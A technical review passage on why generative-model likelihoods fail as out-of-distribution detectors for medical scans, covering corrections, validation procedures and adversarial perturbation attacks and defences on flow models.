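There is evidence that typical sets are not the full explanation. If a trained flow matched its theory, it would map CIFAR-10 photographs to noise at a distance of about √3,072 = 55.4 from the origin. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found that Glow mapped CIFAR-10, house numbers and celebrity faces to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54, so even familiar photographs missed the expected shell. Bomatter and colleagues also cite Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who blame errors in the estimated density rather than typical sets.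 However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, which learn a density without fixing its overall scale, do give these foreign images lower likelihoods, even though their density estimates for those images can be inaccurate.

### Why simple images score well

A related explanation is that images with less contrast get higher likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a simplified flow, they derived an approximation in which lower variance alone predicts a higher likelihood, whatever the model's parameters. When they moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, the likelihoods rose as predicted.

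In the Gaussian example, suppose a set of foreign images has the same mean as the training images but half the standard deviation in every dimension. Then ‖x‖² averages 2,500 instead of 10,000, so the NLL averages 3,750 nats lower.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put this in terms of entropy, the average NLL of images under their own true distribution. Simple images that resemble one another have low entropy. If P is the distribution of the training images, Q that of the foreign images and p the model's density, then, as Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restate the result,

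$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

The left side should be positive for the detector to work. In the half-contrast example with a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is 0 and KL(Q‖p) is 3,181 nats, which favours detection. But the entropy difference H(Q) − H(P) is −6,931 nats, so the total is −3,750 nats. Better training cannot fix this, because the model is already perfect.

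Kim and Yoon also tested the idea by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers. The AUROC of a CIFAR-10 model rose towards 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. The images still showed house numbers, so the detector had been missing them because they were smooth.

Other researchers attribute the problem to what the networks learn. Bomatter and colleagues summarise the argument, made in several papers, that low-level features dominate the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other in almost any photograph, and a model that has learned this rule well will assign a high likelihood to any image that follows it closely, whatever the image shows. In Kamkari and colleagues' geometric account, foreign images lie on low-dimensional surfaces where the density is high but the total probability is negligible.

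Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that a simple non-linear rescaling can reverse which of two points is denser. A hospital that changes the brightness curve of its scans before training may therefore change which scans look improbable. Järve and colleagues also prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if abnormal images are spread uniformly over the space. Diseased scans are not spread this way, since most of a diseased brain looks healthy.

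These explanations are compatible, and several describe the same Gaussian example in different ways. They suggest that smooth, dark or low-contrast scans may be scored as normal too easily, as may scans where disease has replaced detailed tissue with something uniform, such as a large fluid-filled cavity. This is an inference from photographs, but it would fit the chest X-ray and CT results of Shibata and colleagues, whose flow model ranked diseased scans as more normal than healthy ones when they used its likelihood alone.

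### A transformer that flagged every other organ

The most encouraging medical result comes from Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), who wanted to protect a program that outlines bleeding on head CT scans in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*. Such programs can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar input. When the researchers darkened the scans, three standard measures of the program's uncertainty often indicated more confidence in false detections than in true ones.

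Graham and colleagues' filter uses two networks, both trained on 687 head CT scans from several hospitals. The first compresses each scan of 176 × 208 × 176 voxels to a grid of 11 × 13 × 11 = 1,573 codes, each chosen from a codebook of 256. The second, a transformer, computes the log-likelihood of the whole grid, which is the scan's score.

All the test scans that counted as normal, and many or all of the training scans, contained haemorrhages. "Normal" here means similar to the scans used to train the outlining program. The results therefore show how well the filter recognises unsuitable input, but do not show whether it can find disease.

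The normal test set had 47 scans from another hospital. Graham and colleagues compared it with up to 22 scans from each of ten other collections, and with 15 altered versions of each of the 47 scans. The table shows some of the results.

| Test scans | Mean log-likelihood (standard deviation) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal head CT | −5,803 (256) | – |
| Head MRI | −7,288 (134) | 100% |
| Lung CT | −9,957 (289) | 100% |
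| Liver CT | −11,116 (658) | 100% |
| Head CT with the skull removed | −7,226 (125) | 100% |
| Head CT flipped front to back | −7,435 (205) | 100% |
| Head CT with the top slices blanked | −6,382 (214) | 96% |
| Head CT with strong noise (σ = 0.2) | −6,637 (324) | 98% |
| Head CT with mild noise (σ = 0.1) | −5,793 (237) | 49% |
| Head CT flipped left to right | −5,850 (253) | 55% |

The filter separated all ten other collections perfectly, but it could barely distinguish scans with mild noise or left-right flips from normal ones. Graham and colleagues regard this as acceptable because the outlining program still performed well on those scans. They found that a log-likelihood cut-off of −7,000 would remove most scans on which the program did badly. But a flipped scan is dangerous for diagnosis because it puts the bleeding on the wrong side of the head.

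Graham and colleagues' comparison of compression networks appears to contradict their statement that the likelihood paradox did not occur in their experiments and their suggestion that transformers may be more robust to it. With a simpler network that shrank the scans less, the AUROC was 0%, a complete reversal of the ranking, for head MRI, for head CT with the skull removed and for head CT dimmed to 1% of its brightness. One more compression step raised these figures to between 96% and 100%. Adding an adversarial loss, in which another network tries to tell reconstructions from originals, then lowered the figure for the dimmed scans back to 0%. Only some combinations of training losses worked on every foreign collection.

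Here the paradox occurs on medical images, appearing or disappearing depending on design choices that look harmless. A developer with only healthy scans to test on would have had no warning.

### How a lesion disappears in the total

It is much easier to recognise a liver in place of a head than a small tumour in a head. The log-likelihood of a scan is a sum over all its parts, so healthy variation in every part adds to the spread of the total.

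Graham and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 256 in the total score, which is large enough to hide a strong local signal. Suppose a lesion makes five codes less likely by 10 nats each. Each code is then about 22,000 times less probable, but the total changes by only 50 nats, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the totals follow a bell curve and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, the detector would flag about 7% of patients with this lesion. The AUROC would be about 56%.

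Each code stands for a cube with 16 mm sides, so a five-code lesion is not tiny. It covers about 20 cm³, the volume of a ball 3.4 cm across. For the score to flag 90% of patients at the same false-alarm rate, a lesion would have to lower the total by 2.9 standard deviations, or about 750 nats. At 10 nats per code, it would have to cover 75 codes, or about 300 cm³, roughly a fifth of an adult brain. The standard deviation might be smaller across healthy scans alone, since the haemorrhages presumably cause some of the variation in the test set. But even if it were half as large, the 20 cm³ lesion would lower the total by only 0.4 standard deviations.

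Checking the codes' log-likelihoods individually, before summing them, can reveal anomalies that the total misses. Graham and colleagues arranged the log-likelihoods in the codes' original grid and enlarged it to the size of the scan. These maps showed low likelihood where the researchers had blanked slices or removed the skull. A detector can then score a scan by its least likely region, as SimpleSliceNet does with pixels, or by the volume of tissue beyond a local threshold, as the MRI filter of Kadhim and colleagues does.

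Local scoring has drawbacks. Each of the 1,573 codes can trigger a false alarm. If the codes varied independently, keeping the false-alarm rate for whole scans at 5% would require each healthy code to exceed its threshold only about once in 30,000 scans. A transformer also scores each code based on the earlier ones, so the first code in a lesion may seem unlikely while later ones seem likely because they follow from it. A lesion much smaller than a 16 mm cube may disappear during compression. A local map also won't show an anomaly spread thinly over the whole organ, such as a mild general loss of tissue.

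Cao, Lu and colleagues make the same argument about averaging in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). They follow only one part of the input through a continuous flow and use the rest as context, so the healthy part of a scan could in principle calibrate the detector to the patient. They tested the method on mispronounced speech sounds and mention disease detection only as a possible use.

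### Corrections to the likelihood and what each assumes

Researchers have proposed many fixes for the whole-image score. Each relies on an assumption about how abnormal images differ from normal ones, and that assumption often fails on some pair of image datasets.

A likelihood ratio subtracts an image's log-likelihood under a second, "background" model from its log-likelihood under the main model. Whatever makes an image easy to predict in general should raise both likelihoods and cancel out. Ren and colleagues trained the background model on perturbed copies of the original data and reached an AUROC of 93.0% in distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The method assumes that the background model captures only the irrelevant features. If it also learns what makes tissue look healthy, the useful signal cancels too.

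Likelihood regret, a method by Xiao and colleagues, avoids the second training set. It retunes the model on the test image and measures how much the image's likelihood improves. This requires extra optimisation for every scan.

Complexity correction replaces the background model with a file compressor. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size of the image, in bits per dimension, from its NLL. A smooth image has a low NLL but also compresses to a small file, so it no longer gets an advantage. This assumes that a compressor such as PNG, built for general graphics, finds the same regularities as the generative model.

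The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) uses several models trained from different random starting points:

$$\text{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

A low WAIC marks an image as foreign. The variance term lowers the score of images whose likelihoods vary between the models, so the method assumes that this variation is small for familiar images and large for foreign ones. Choi and colleagues got good results with five models but could not explain them, because in their Gaussian example WAIC was highest at the mean image, just like the plain likelihood. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the results.

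Typicality tests flag a score that is too good as well as one that is too bad. For a batch of M images, the test statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

where Ĥ is the average NLL of the training images. In the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, the mean image lies about 71 standard deviations from the average NLL, so this test catches it easily. The assumption is that foreign images have a different average NLL, in either direction. Where the NLLs overlap, the test fails. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of scores as the faces.

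Detection also improves with batch size. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues detected 42% of batches of house-number images when each batch held two images, and all of them when each held ten. Patients need individual decisions, so the large-batch results don't carry over to diagnosis. Testing each day's scans together could still help detect a change in the scanner.

Bomatter and colleagues compared several corrections on single photographs, using the same architecture throughout. One was density of states estimation (DoSE), which checks whether several statistics of the flow, including the likelihood, have values typical of the training data. Their own method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), maps the image to noise and tests whether the resulting values look Gaussian and are free of repeating patterns. It does not use the likelihood. The table shows the AUROC for each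 method.

| Normal set → abnormal set | Likelihood | Complexity | WAIC | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 10.5% | 78.2% | 33.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 49.6% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| House numbers → faces | 99.9% | 88.4% | 73.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
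| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 22.4% | 60.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| Faces → house numbers | 17.9% | 7.7% | 44.9% | 65.6% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

Complexity correction improved results on the well-known pair in the first row but worsened them on four of the six pairs. WAIC never did well. Much of this literature tests corrections only on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. A developer who did the same would have learned little about the other rows.

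SITN has the best overall results, but there are reasons to doubt that they would transfer to medical scans. Bomatter and colleagues report that their network has difficulty turning large patches of constant background into proper noise, even in familiar images, and so raises false alarms on them. Most CT and MRI scans have large areas of black background. Small lesions may also be diluted in SITN, because it computes its statistics over the whole image.

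Two other recent proposals use networks pretrained for image recognition. In one, Järve and colleagues fit a diffusion model to such a network's features and compute the likelihood in that feature space. The method distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, with an AUROC of 86.9%. It relies on the features preserving whatever distinguishes the abnormal images, which is uncertain for a network never trained on scans.

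Kim and Yoon compare each image with stored features of normal images, add more noise the less similar it is, and then compute the likelihood with a flow. The method works about as well when the flow receives only the noise. That result fits the entropy explanation, but it also means that the feature comparison is what detects anomalies, so a hospital could use the feature distance directly.

### The evidence from medical scans

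Few studies have tested these corrections on medical scans. The likelihood ratio has the most direct support. The Bayes score of Shibata and colleagues is a likelihood ratio, and it ranked scans far better than their plain likelihood did, but it required a second training set that included sick patients.

In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) instead use the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how fast the log-likelihood changes as the image changes, and test it on brain MRI. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* describes this gradient as a measure of typicality. In the Gaussian example, its length equals the distance from the mean, so it is 0 at the mean image and about 100 in typical samples. Because the gradient can also be small around an isolated cluster of outliers, Mahmood and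 colleagues measure it at ten levels of added noise and learn which combinations of gradient lengths are normal.

The model was trained on MRI slices from children aged 9 to 11 and tested on younger children. The AUROC was 99.9% for one-year-olds and fell to 95.0% for six-year-olds, whose brains look more mature. This tests for age rather than disease, and the two groups came from different research studies, so differences in scanners or processing may also have contributed to the result.

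Likelihoods have done better on data other than images. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, trained a flow on intensive-care records and detected patients with COVID-19, which was absent from the training data, with an AUROC above 90%. Such records lack the smooth backgrounds and neighbouring pixels that seem to cause much of the trouble in images, so this result is weak evidence about scans.

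### A validation procedure

Since no correction works everywhere, a developer has to test the particular detector, with its final preprocessing and a threshold fixed beforehand on healthy scans. The developer can start with the easiest tests by scoring a blank image, the average of all training scans, scans of other organs, and healthy scans after blurring, dimming, flipping or blanking some slices. These tests take little time and need no scans of diseased patients, and they would have exposed the reversed rankings in the weaker models of Graham and colleagues.

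Hospitals will also meet images that differ from the training data in ordinary use. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways this can happen. The table applies them to a detector meant to find disease on head CT.

| Source of the difference | Example to test | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of imaging | Head MRI sent by mistake | Flag |
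| Area of the body | Neck or chest CT | Flag |
| Imaging view | Tilted or mirrored head | Flag if it could mislead a reader |
| Image quality | Movement, metal streaks, heavy noise | Flag if the scan is unreadable |
| Scanner and processing | Healthy people on a scanner absent from training | Pass |
| Kind of abnormality | A disease absent from all tuning data | Flag |
| Patient group | Healthy older people, healthy children | Pass if the detector will serve them |

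Tests on scans that a detector should not flag are as important as tests on scans that it should. If healthy scans come from one hospital and diseased scans from another, a detector can reach a high AUROC by recognising the scanner. Healthy and diseased test scans should therefore come from the same scanners, and the results should give the false-alarm rate for each scanner. With 200 healthy scans per scanner, a true rate of 5% will usually be measured as between 2% and 8%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious shift.

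To test a detector on unfamiliar diseases, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend using patients excluded by the study's entry criteria, or withholding a whole diagnosis during development. If the detector is trained only on healthy scans, the withheld diagnosis must also be absent from the scans used to choose the threshold, the compression network or the correction.

Lesion size needs its own test. The developer can insert artificial lesions of, say, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 cm³ into healthy scans, in several places and with several levels of contrast. Scoring each scan with and without the lesion shows how far the score shifts, and the developer can compare that shift with the spread of scores among healthy people. For a whole-scan score that follows a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation gives a sensitivity of only 26% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and a sensitivity of 90% requires a shift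 of almost three standard deviations. The developer must also confirm the result on real lesions, because artificial ones may have unnaturally sharp edges. About 100 real lesions in each size band would be enough to estimate the sensitivity to within 10 percentage points.

The developer should also compare the detector with crude alternatives, such as the scan's average brightness, its compressed file size, or its distance to stored features. If one of these does equally well, the likelihood adds computation without improving detection. Finally, the developer should retrain the system several times and repeat the tests, since small design changes reversed the rankings in Graham and colleagues' study.

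Some failures can be fixed. Too many false alarms on one scanner may call for a separate threshold or more training scans, and a blank image that passes as normal may need only a simple check before scoring. But the project should stop, at least in its current form, if diseased scans score as more normal than healthy ones from the same scanner, or if the detector's sensitivity to the smallest lesion that would change treatment is no higher than its false-alarm rate. For lesions of that size, a flag does not help show whether disease is present, and moving the threshold will not fix this.

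## How a small change to an image moves its likelihood

A detector can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about a scan that someone has altered on purpose. Unlike random noise, an attacker who knows the model can work out which change to the pixels moves the score most. Pope and colleagues did this analytically for a Gaussian density and experimentally for Glow and RealNVP. Like that work, the later studies of attacked densities used no medical images, only photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, so any conclusion about scans is an inference.

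### The worst change of a given length

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x. In the log-likelihood of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix K, this changes only the last term, which becomes

$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu+\delta)^{T}K^{-1}(x-\mu+\delta)$$

In their theoretical analysis, Pope and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of δ to ε and look for the δ that lowers the log-likelihood most. The answer is easiest to read along the eigenvectors of K, the directions in which images vary independently of each other. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and dᵢ is the image's distance from the mean along it, the worst perturbation is

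$$\delta_i=\frac{d_i}{\nu\lambda_i-1}$$

where ν is a single number, large enough to keep every denominator positive, that gives δ the length ε. The denominator is smallest where the variance is smallest, so most of the change goes into the directions in which healthy images vary least. For an image exactly at the mean, the whole change goes into the single direction of least variance. If the variance is the same in every direction, the worst change points straight away from the mean.

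In a Gaussian model with variances of 1 and 0.01 along two directions, moving an image a distance of 0.3 from the mean lowers its log-likelihood by 0.3²/(2 × 1) = 0.045 along the wide direction and by 0.3²/(2 × 0.01) = 4.5 along the narrow one. The drops differ because the same distance is 0.3 standard deviations in the wide direction and 3 in the narrow one.

The effect is larger for a more typical image, which lies one standard deviation from the mean in both directions. Moving it 0.3 further out lowers the log-likelihood by 0.35 along the wide direction and by 7.5 along the narrow one.

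In the two-pixel scan with a correlation of 0.9, moving along the narrow direction brightens one pixel and darkens the other. Neighbouring pixels in a real scan also tend to have similar brightness, so the narrow directions of a scan model are probably grainy, fine-scale patterns. A radiologist would have trouble seeing such a pattern at low contrast.

Pope and colleagues derive only the likelihood-lowering perturbation, but the same method gives the likelihood-raising one, δᵢ = −dᵢ/(1 + νλᵢ). This perturbation also corrects the narrow directions first. An image 4 standard deviations out in either the narrow or the wide direction has an NLL 8 nats above the minimum. A change of length 0.3 reduces this excess to 0.5 nats in the narrow direction, but only to 6.8 in the wide one. Hiding an abnormality that shows up as odd fine texture would thus take a much smaller change than hiding one that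 shows up as a large displaced structure.

### Why large images are easier to attack

In an image with many pixels, tiny changes outside the abnormality can together outweigh its effect on the likelihood. Unlike in the comparison above, the attacker then doesn't have to undo the abnormality itself.

If the pixels of a 512 × 512 image are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, the NLL of healthy images has a standard deviation of √(D/2), or 362 nats, where D = 262,144 is the number of pixel values. If an attacker moves every pixel away from its mean by 1% of σ, each pixel adds only about 0.008 nats on average, but the total NLL rises by about 2,100 nats, or 5.8 standard deviations. The same change would raise the NLL of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, by only 0.6 standard deviations, because the effect of the attack grows in proportion to D while the natural variation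 grows in proportion to √D.

Correlation between pixels does not protect the detector. In a correlated Gaussian, healthy scores have the same spread of √(D/2) as when pixels are independent, and the score is at least as sensitive to small changes in individual pixels.

An attacker could also hide a lesion by lowering the image's NLL. Suppose the lesion raises the NLL by 3 standard deviations, or 1,086 nats. Moving every pixel towards its mean by about 0.5% of σ would cancel this. If σ is 20 grey levels, that is a tenth of a grey level per pixel. An 8-bit file cannot store a change that small, but moving about one pixel in nine by a full grey level has the same effect. The lesion would remain plainly visible. A test that also flags unusually low NLLs would not help, since the attacker can stop when the score reaches a typical value.

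Real flows are not Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide to how the problem scales. But they suggest that results on small photographs may understate the danger for full-size scans.

### Following the gradient

For a deep flow no formula gives the worst perturbation, so Pope and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. They replace the classifier's loss with the NLL:

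$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\mathrm{NLL}(x^{(t)})\right)$$

The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the NLL. PGD uses only this sign and moves every pixel by the same small step α in the direction that makes the image less probable. The projection then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit, and PGD repeats both steps. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign makes the attack raise the likelihood instead. Both versions are white-box attacks because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. In these experiments, unlike in the theory, ε limits the change to each pixel separately and is measured in grey levels.

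With steps of one grey level and the thresholds used earlier, the attack on the two-pixel detector requires the following values of ε.

| Attack | Independent pixels | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy image (105, 62) to a false alarm | 9 | 4 |
| Abnormal image (110, 80) to a false normal | 8 | 9 |

For the healthy image, the attack on the independent model brightens both pixels. The attack on the correlated model brightens pixel 1 and darkens pixel 2, which breaks the pattern the model has learned. The correlated model is the better detector, since it flagged the mismatched image that the independent model passed. But the correlation it learned also lets an attack cause a false alarm with less than half the change needed for the independent model. A model that fits healthy anatomy more closely may likewise be easier to attack in this way.

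### What the attacks did to Glow and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues raised Glow's average score on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension, or by about 8,900 bits per photograph, with a change of one grey level per pixel (ε = 1), which nobody could see. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 grey levels would score 8 bits per dimension on every image. The increase from 3.4 to 6.3 is much larger than the difference of about 1.1 bits per dimension between the average scores of the CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers that Nalisnick and colleagues compared.

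At ε = 8 the average reached 2.0 million bits per dimension. This average is a poor measure of how improbable the images are, because Glow's scores on CIFAR-10 are unstable from ε = 8 upwards and can reach 10¹⁶, as Pope and colleagues report in their appendix. Their example image of a frog went from 1.6 to 150 at the same ε, so a few enormous values must dominate the average. A score of either 150 or 2.0 million would trigger a false alarm in a detector. A program could reject any image with an absurdly high NLL and request the file again, but this would not catch the attack at ε = 1.

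RealNVP was also vulnerable. On celebrity faces, its average rose from 2.9 to 24.9 bits per dimension after 50 steps of PGD.

For the likelihood-raising attack, Pope and colleagues started from an image of uniform random noise and ran 100 steps. The attack lowered the image's NLL from 11 to 4.2 bits per dimension, still above the average of 3.4 for real photographs, and the result still looked like noise. The experiment does not show whether a detector would accept this image as normal, because Pope and colleagues report scores rather than detection rates. A detector with a threshold that accepted the least typical 5% of real photographs might well accept it.

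Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the likelihood-lowering attack on more flows in *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*. They were interested in lossless compression, where a program gives shorter codes to more probable images, so an attack that raises the NLL also makes the file larger. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in bits per dimension, after ten steps of PGD.

| Model | Unaltered | Random noise, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 3 |
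|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 3.39 | 4.21 | 6.60 | 14.12 | 25.31 |
| RealNVP | 3.53 | 4.35 | 6.82 | 7.47 | 8.14 |
| Flow++ | 3.21 | 4.06 | 6.69 | 9.83 | 10.99 |
| Residual Flow | 3.12 | 4.03 | 5.62 | 7.02 | 8.12 |

Their result for Glow at ε = 1 is close to the 6.3 that Pope and colleagues found. Random noise of the same size also raises the NLL, but PGD raises it about four times as much in Glow. The other flows are fragile too, so the weakness is not peculiar to one design, although Glow deteriorates much faster as ε grows. (Flow++ had not finished training, which may have affected its scores.)

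Xia and colleagues trace the fragility to two features of these networks. First, in coupling layers that rescale part of the image (affine layers), nothing limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Second, to save computation, many flows send some variables straight to the output after the early layers and use a small network to predict the mean and spread of each one. If the predicted spread is tiny, a slight error in the prediction greatly lowers the likelihood, as in the narrow direction of the Gaussian example.

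Their improved attack, auto-weighted PGD, measures which of these outputs lost the most likelihood in the last step and focuses on that output in the next. It raised Glow's score at ε = 1 from 6.60 to 7.62. But the explanation is probably incomplete. RealNVP also has affine layers and early outputs, yet the attack raised its score only to 8.16 at ε = 3, compared with 28.27 for Glow.

### Training on attacked images

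The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model with PGD and then adjusts its parameters to make the attacked images more probable. Pope and colleagues did this with ε = 8 and ten attack steps. The resulting model withstood attacks better but gave unaltered photographs a higher NLL, because it was trained only on attacked ones.

They therefore proposed hybrid training, in which half the images in each batch are unaltered and half are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid Glow model averaged 3.6 bits per dimension on unaltered photographs, close to the original model's 3.4. On photographs attacked at ε = 8, it averaged 5.9, compared with 2.0 million for the original model. The example frog scored 1.7 before the attack and 2.7 after it.

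Xia and colleagues compared both kinds of training on an integer discrete flow, a compression model that works directly with whole grey levels. They trained the defended models against attacks with ε = 5. They also tried their own defence, R-IDF, which penalises large weights in the network that predicts the first early output and uses no attacked images. The figures below are their compression ratios converted into bits per dimension. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension, the worst possible result in this application.

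| Training | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| R-IDF | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| R-IDF with hybrid | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Hybrid training gives most of the protection of adversarial training but worsens the fit much less. R-IDF protects slightly less but takes 6.5 minutes per pass through the training data instead of 69, which would matter a great deal for three-dimensional scans.

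None of these defences clearly solves the problem for a detector. The hybrid Glow model's likelihood score still moves by an average of 2.3 bits per dimension at ε = 8, about twice the difference in scores between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. With a threshold set on unaltered images, the model would probably still flag many healthy images that had been attacked. Measuring the false-alarm rate under attack would test this.

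### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Pope and colleagues also prove that adversarial training works for a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. The worst perturbation pushes each image straight away from the mean. Refitting the Gaussian to the perturbed images leaves the mean where it was and enlarges the variance. According to their formula, the variance after m rounds is

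$$\sigma^2(1+\alpha)^m,\qquad \alpha=\frac{2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert+\epsilon^2}{n}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and z is standard Gaussian noise, whose average length is close to √n. (This α is a growth rate, unrelated to the step size in PGD.) A wider Gaussian is flatter, so an attack changes the log-likelihood less. The theorem states that, after enough rounds, the fall stays below any chosen limit with high probability. The price is a worse fit to unaltered images, whose average log-likelihood drops by

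$$\frac n2\left[\log(1+\alpha)^m+\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^m}-1\right]$$

The exponential growth assumes that α stays fixed from round to round. The formula for α measures ε in units of σ, so keeping α fixed means enlarging the perturbation as the Gaussian widens, but a real attacker's bound on the perturbation's size stays the same regardless of the defender's model.

With a fixed ε, growth is much slower. Images lie at a distance of about σ√n from the mean, and the attack moves them ε further out, so the standard deviation grows by only about ε/√n. If each round perturbs the images from the previous round, the standard deviation grows linearly, reaching about σ + mε/√n after m rounds. If each round starts from the unaltered images, as in standard adversarial training, the attack produces the same perturbed images every time, so nothing changes after the first round.

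The table compares these cases after ten rounds, for n = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 1. The last two columns give the average loss of log-likelihood, in nats.

| How the model was trained | Standard deviation | Loss under attack | Loss on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 1.0 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Perturbation grows with the spread | 14.9 | 0.02 | 22.0 |
| Fixed ε, added again each round | 4.1 | 0.21 | 9.5 |
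| Fixed ε, from unaltered images each round | 1.3 | 2.09 | 0.6 |

The bottom row is closest to how developers train deep models. In that case, further rounds do not increase robustness, so the guarantee that the loss will fall below any chosen limit does not apply.

In this model the NLL depends only on an image's distance from the mean. Widening the Gaussian makes the NLL more stable by shrinking the effect of an attack, but it shrinks the differences between healthy and abnormal images by the same factor. Once the hospital resets the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, the detector flags exactly the same images as before, attacked or not.

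Adversarial training can change decisions when the variances differ between directions. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, one round of training with ε = 0.3 raises the narrow variance to about 0.15 and hardly affects the wide one. A change of length 0.3 at the mean then lowers the log-likelihood by at most 0.3 instead of 4.5. But the abnormal image that was 4 standard deviations from the mean in the narrow direction is now only about 1 away, and its excess NLL falls from 8 to 0.5, so the detector would classify it as normal even without an attack.

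This trade-off is more worrying for medicine than the loss of fit that Pope and colleagues plot. A defence against false alarms can make the model less sensitive to the departures from normal that some diseases produce. After adversarial training, developers should therefore measure sensitivity to unaltered lesions again, even if the NLL of healthy scans has barely risen.

### One perturbation for every image

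So far the attacker has calculated a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that lowers the likelihood of most images. For a Gaussian, the part of the effect that depends on the individual image averages to zero over all healthy images, so the pattern that lowers the average log-likelihood most has length ε and points in the direction of least variance. In the running example, it lowers the average log-likelihood by 4.5.

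Pope and colleagues find that adversarial training does not defend against this attack. Adding one pattern to all the training images shifts their mean but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the retrained Gaussian is as narrow as before. Adding the pattern again to the shifted images lowers their likelihood by as much as it lowered that of the original images before retraining. Adding it to unaltered images now moves them to the new mean and raises their likelihood, but an attacker can subtract the pattern instead. This leaves an average image twice as far from the new mean as it started and lowers its log-likelihood by 13.5.

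However, the failure depends on how the defender trains the model. For a Gaussian, adding the pattern lowers the average log-likelihood as much as subtracting it. If the defender adds it to half of the training images and subtracts it from the other half, the mean does not change and the variance in the narrow direction rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The universal attack then lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.45 instead of 4.5. The defence works in this case, but with the same loss of sensitivity to abnormalities in the narrow direction.

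Deep flows are also vulnerable to small perturbations. Xia and colleagues picked a CIFAR-10 photograph at random, calculated a perturbation for it, and added the same perturbation to other photographs, repeating the experiment twenty times. With ordinary PGD at ε = 1, the compression ratio of the other photographs fell from 2.41 to 1.53, equivalent to a rise from 3.3 to 5.2 bits per dimension. Calculating a separate perturbation for each photograph raised the figure to 5.8, so the shared perturbation had most of the effect of an individual one. Someone with access to the model could therefore prepare a perturbation in advance and apply it to images they had never seen.

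### The missing evidence on hidden disease

The most dangerous attack in diagnosis raises the likelihood of a diseased scan, and we have the least evidence about it. The main defence tables of Pope and colleagues cover only attacks that lower likelihood. Their likelihood-raising attack starts from random noise, and they did not test any defence against it. The version published in 2020 concludes that hybrid training significantly improves robustness, but this is based only on measurements of likelihood-lowering attacks.

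Noise is also a poor substitute for a lesion. An image of uniform noise is abnormal in every pixel and starts at 11 bits per dimension, far above the normal value of about 3.4. A diseased scan shows mostly healthy tissue and may exceed the threshold only slightly, so a much smaller reduction in its score could be enough. In this respect, hiding a lesion should be easier than disguising noise. However, the altered image must still look like a plausible scan, and the Gaussian calculations only suggest that this is possible.

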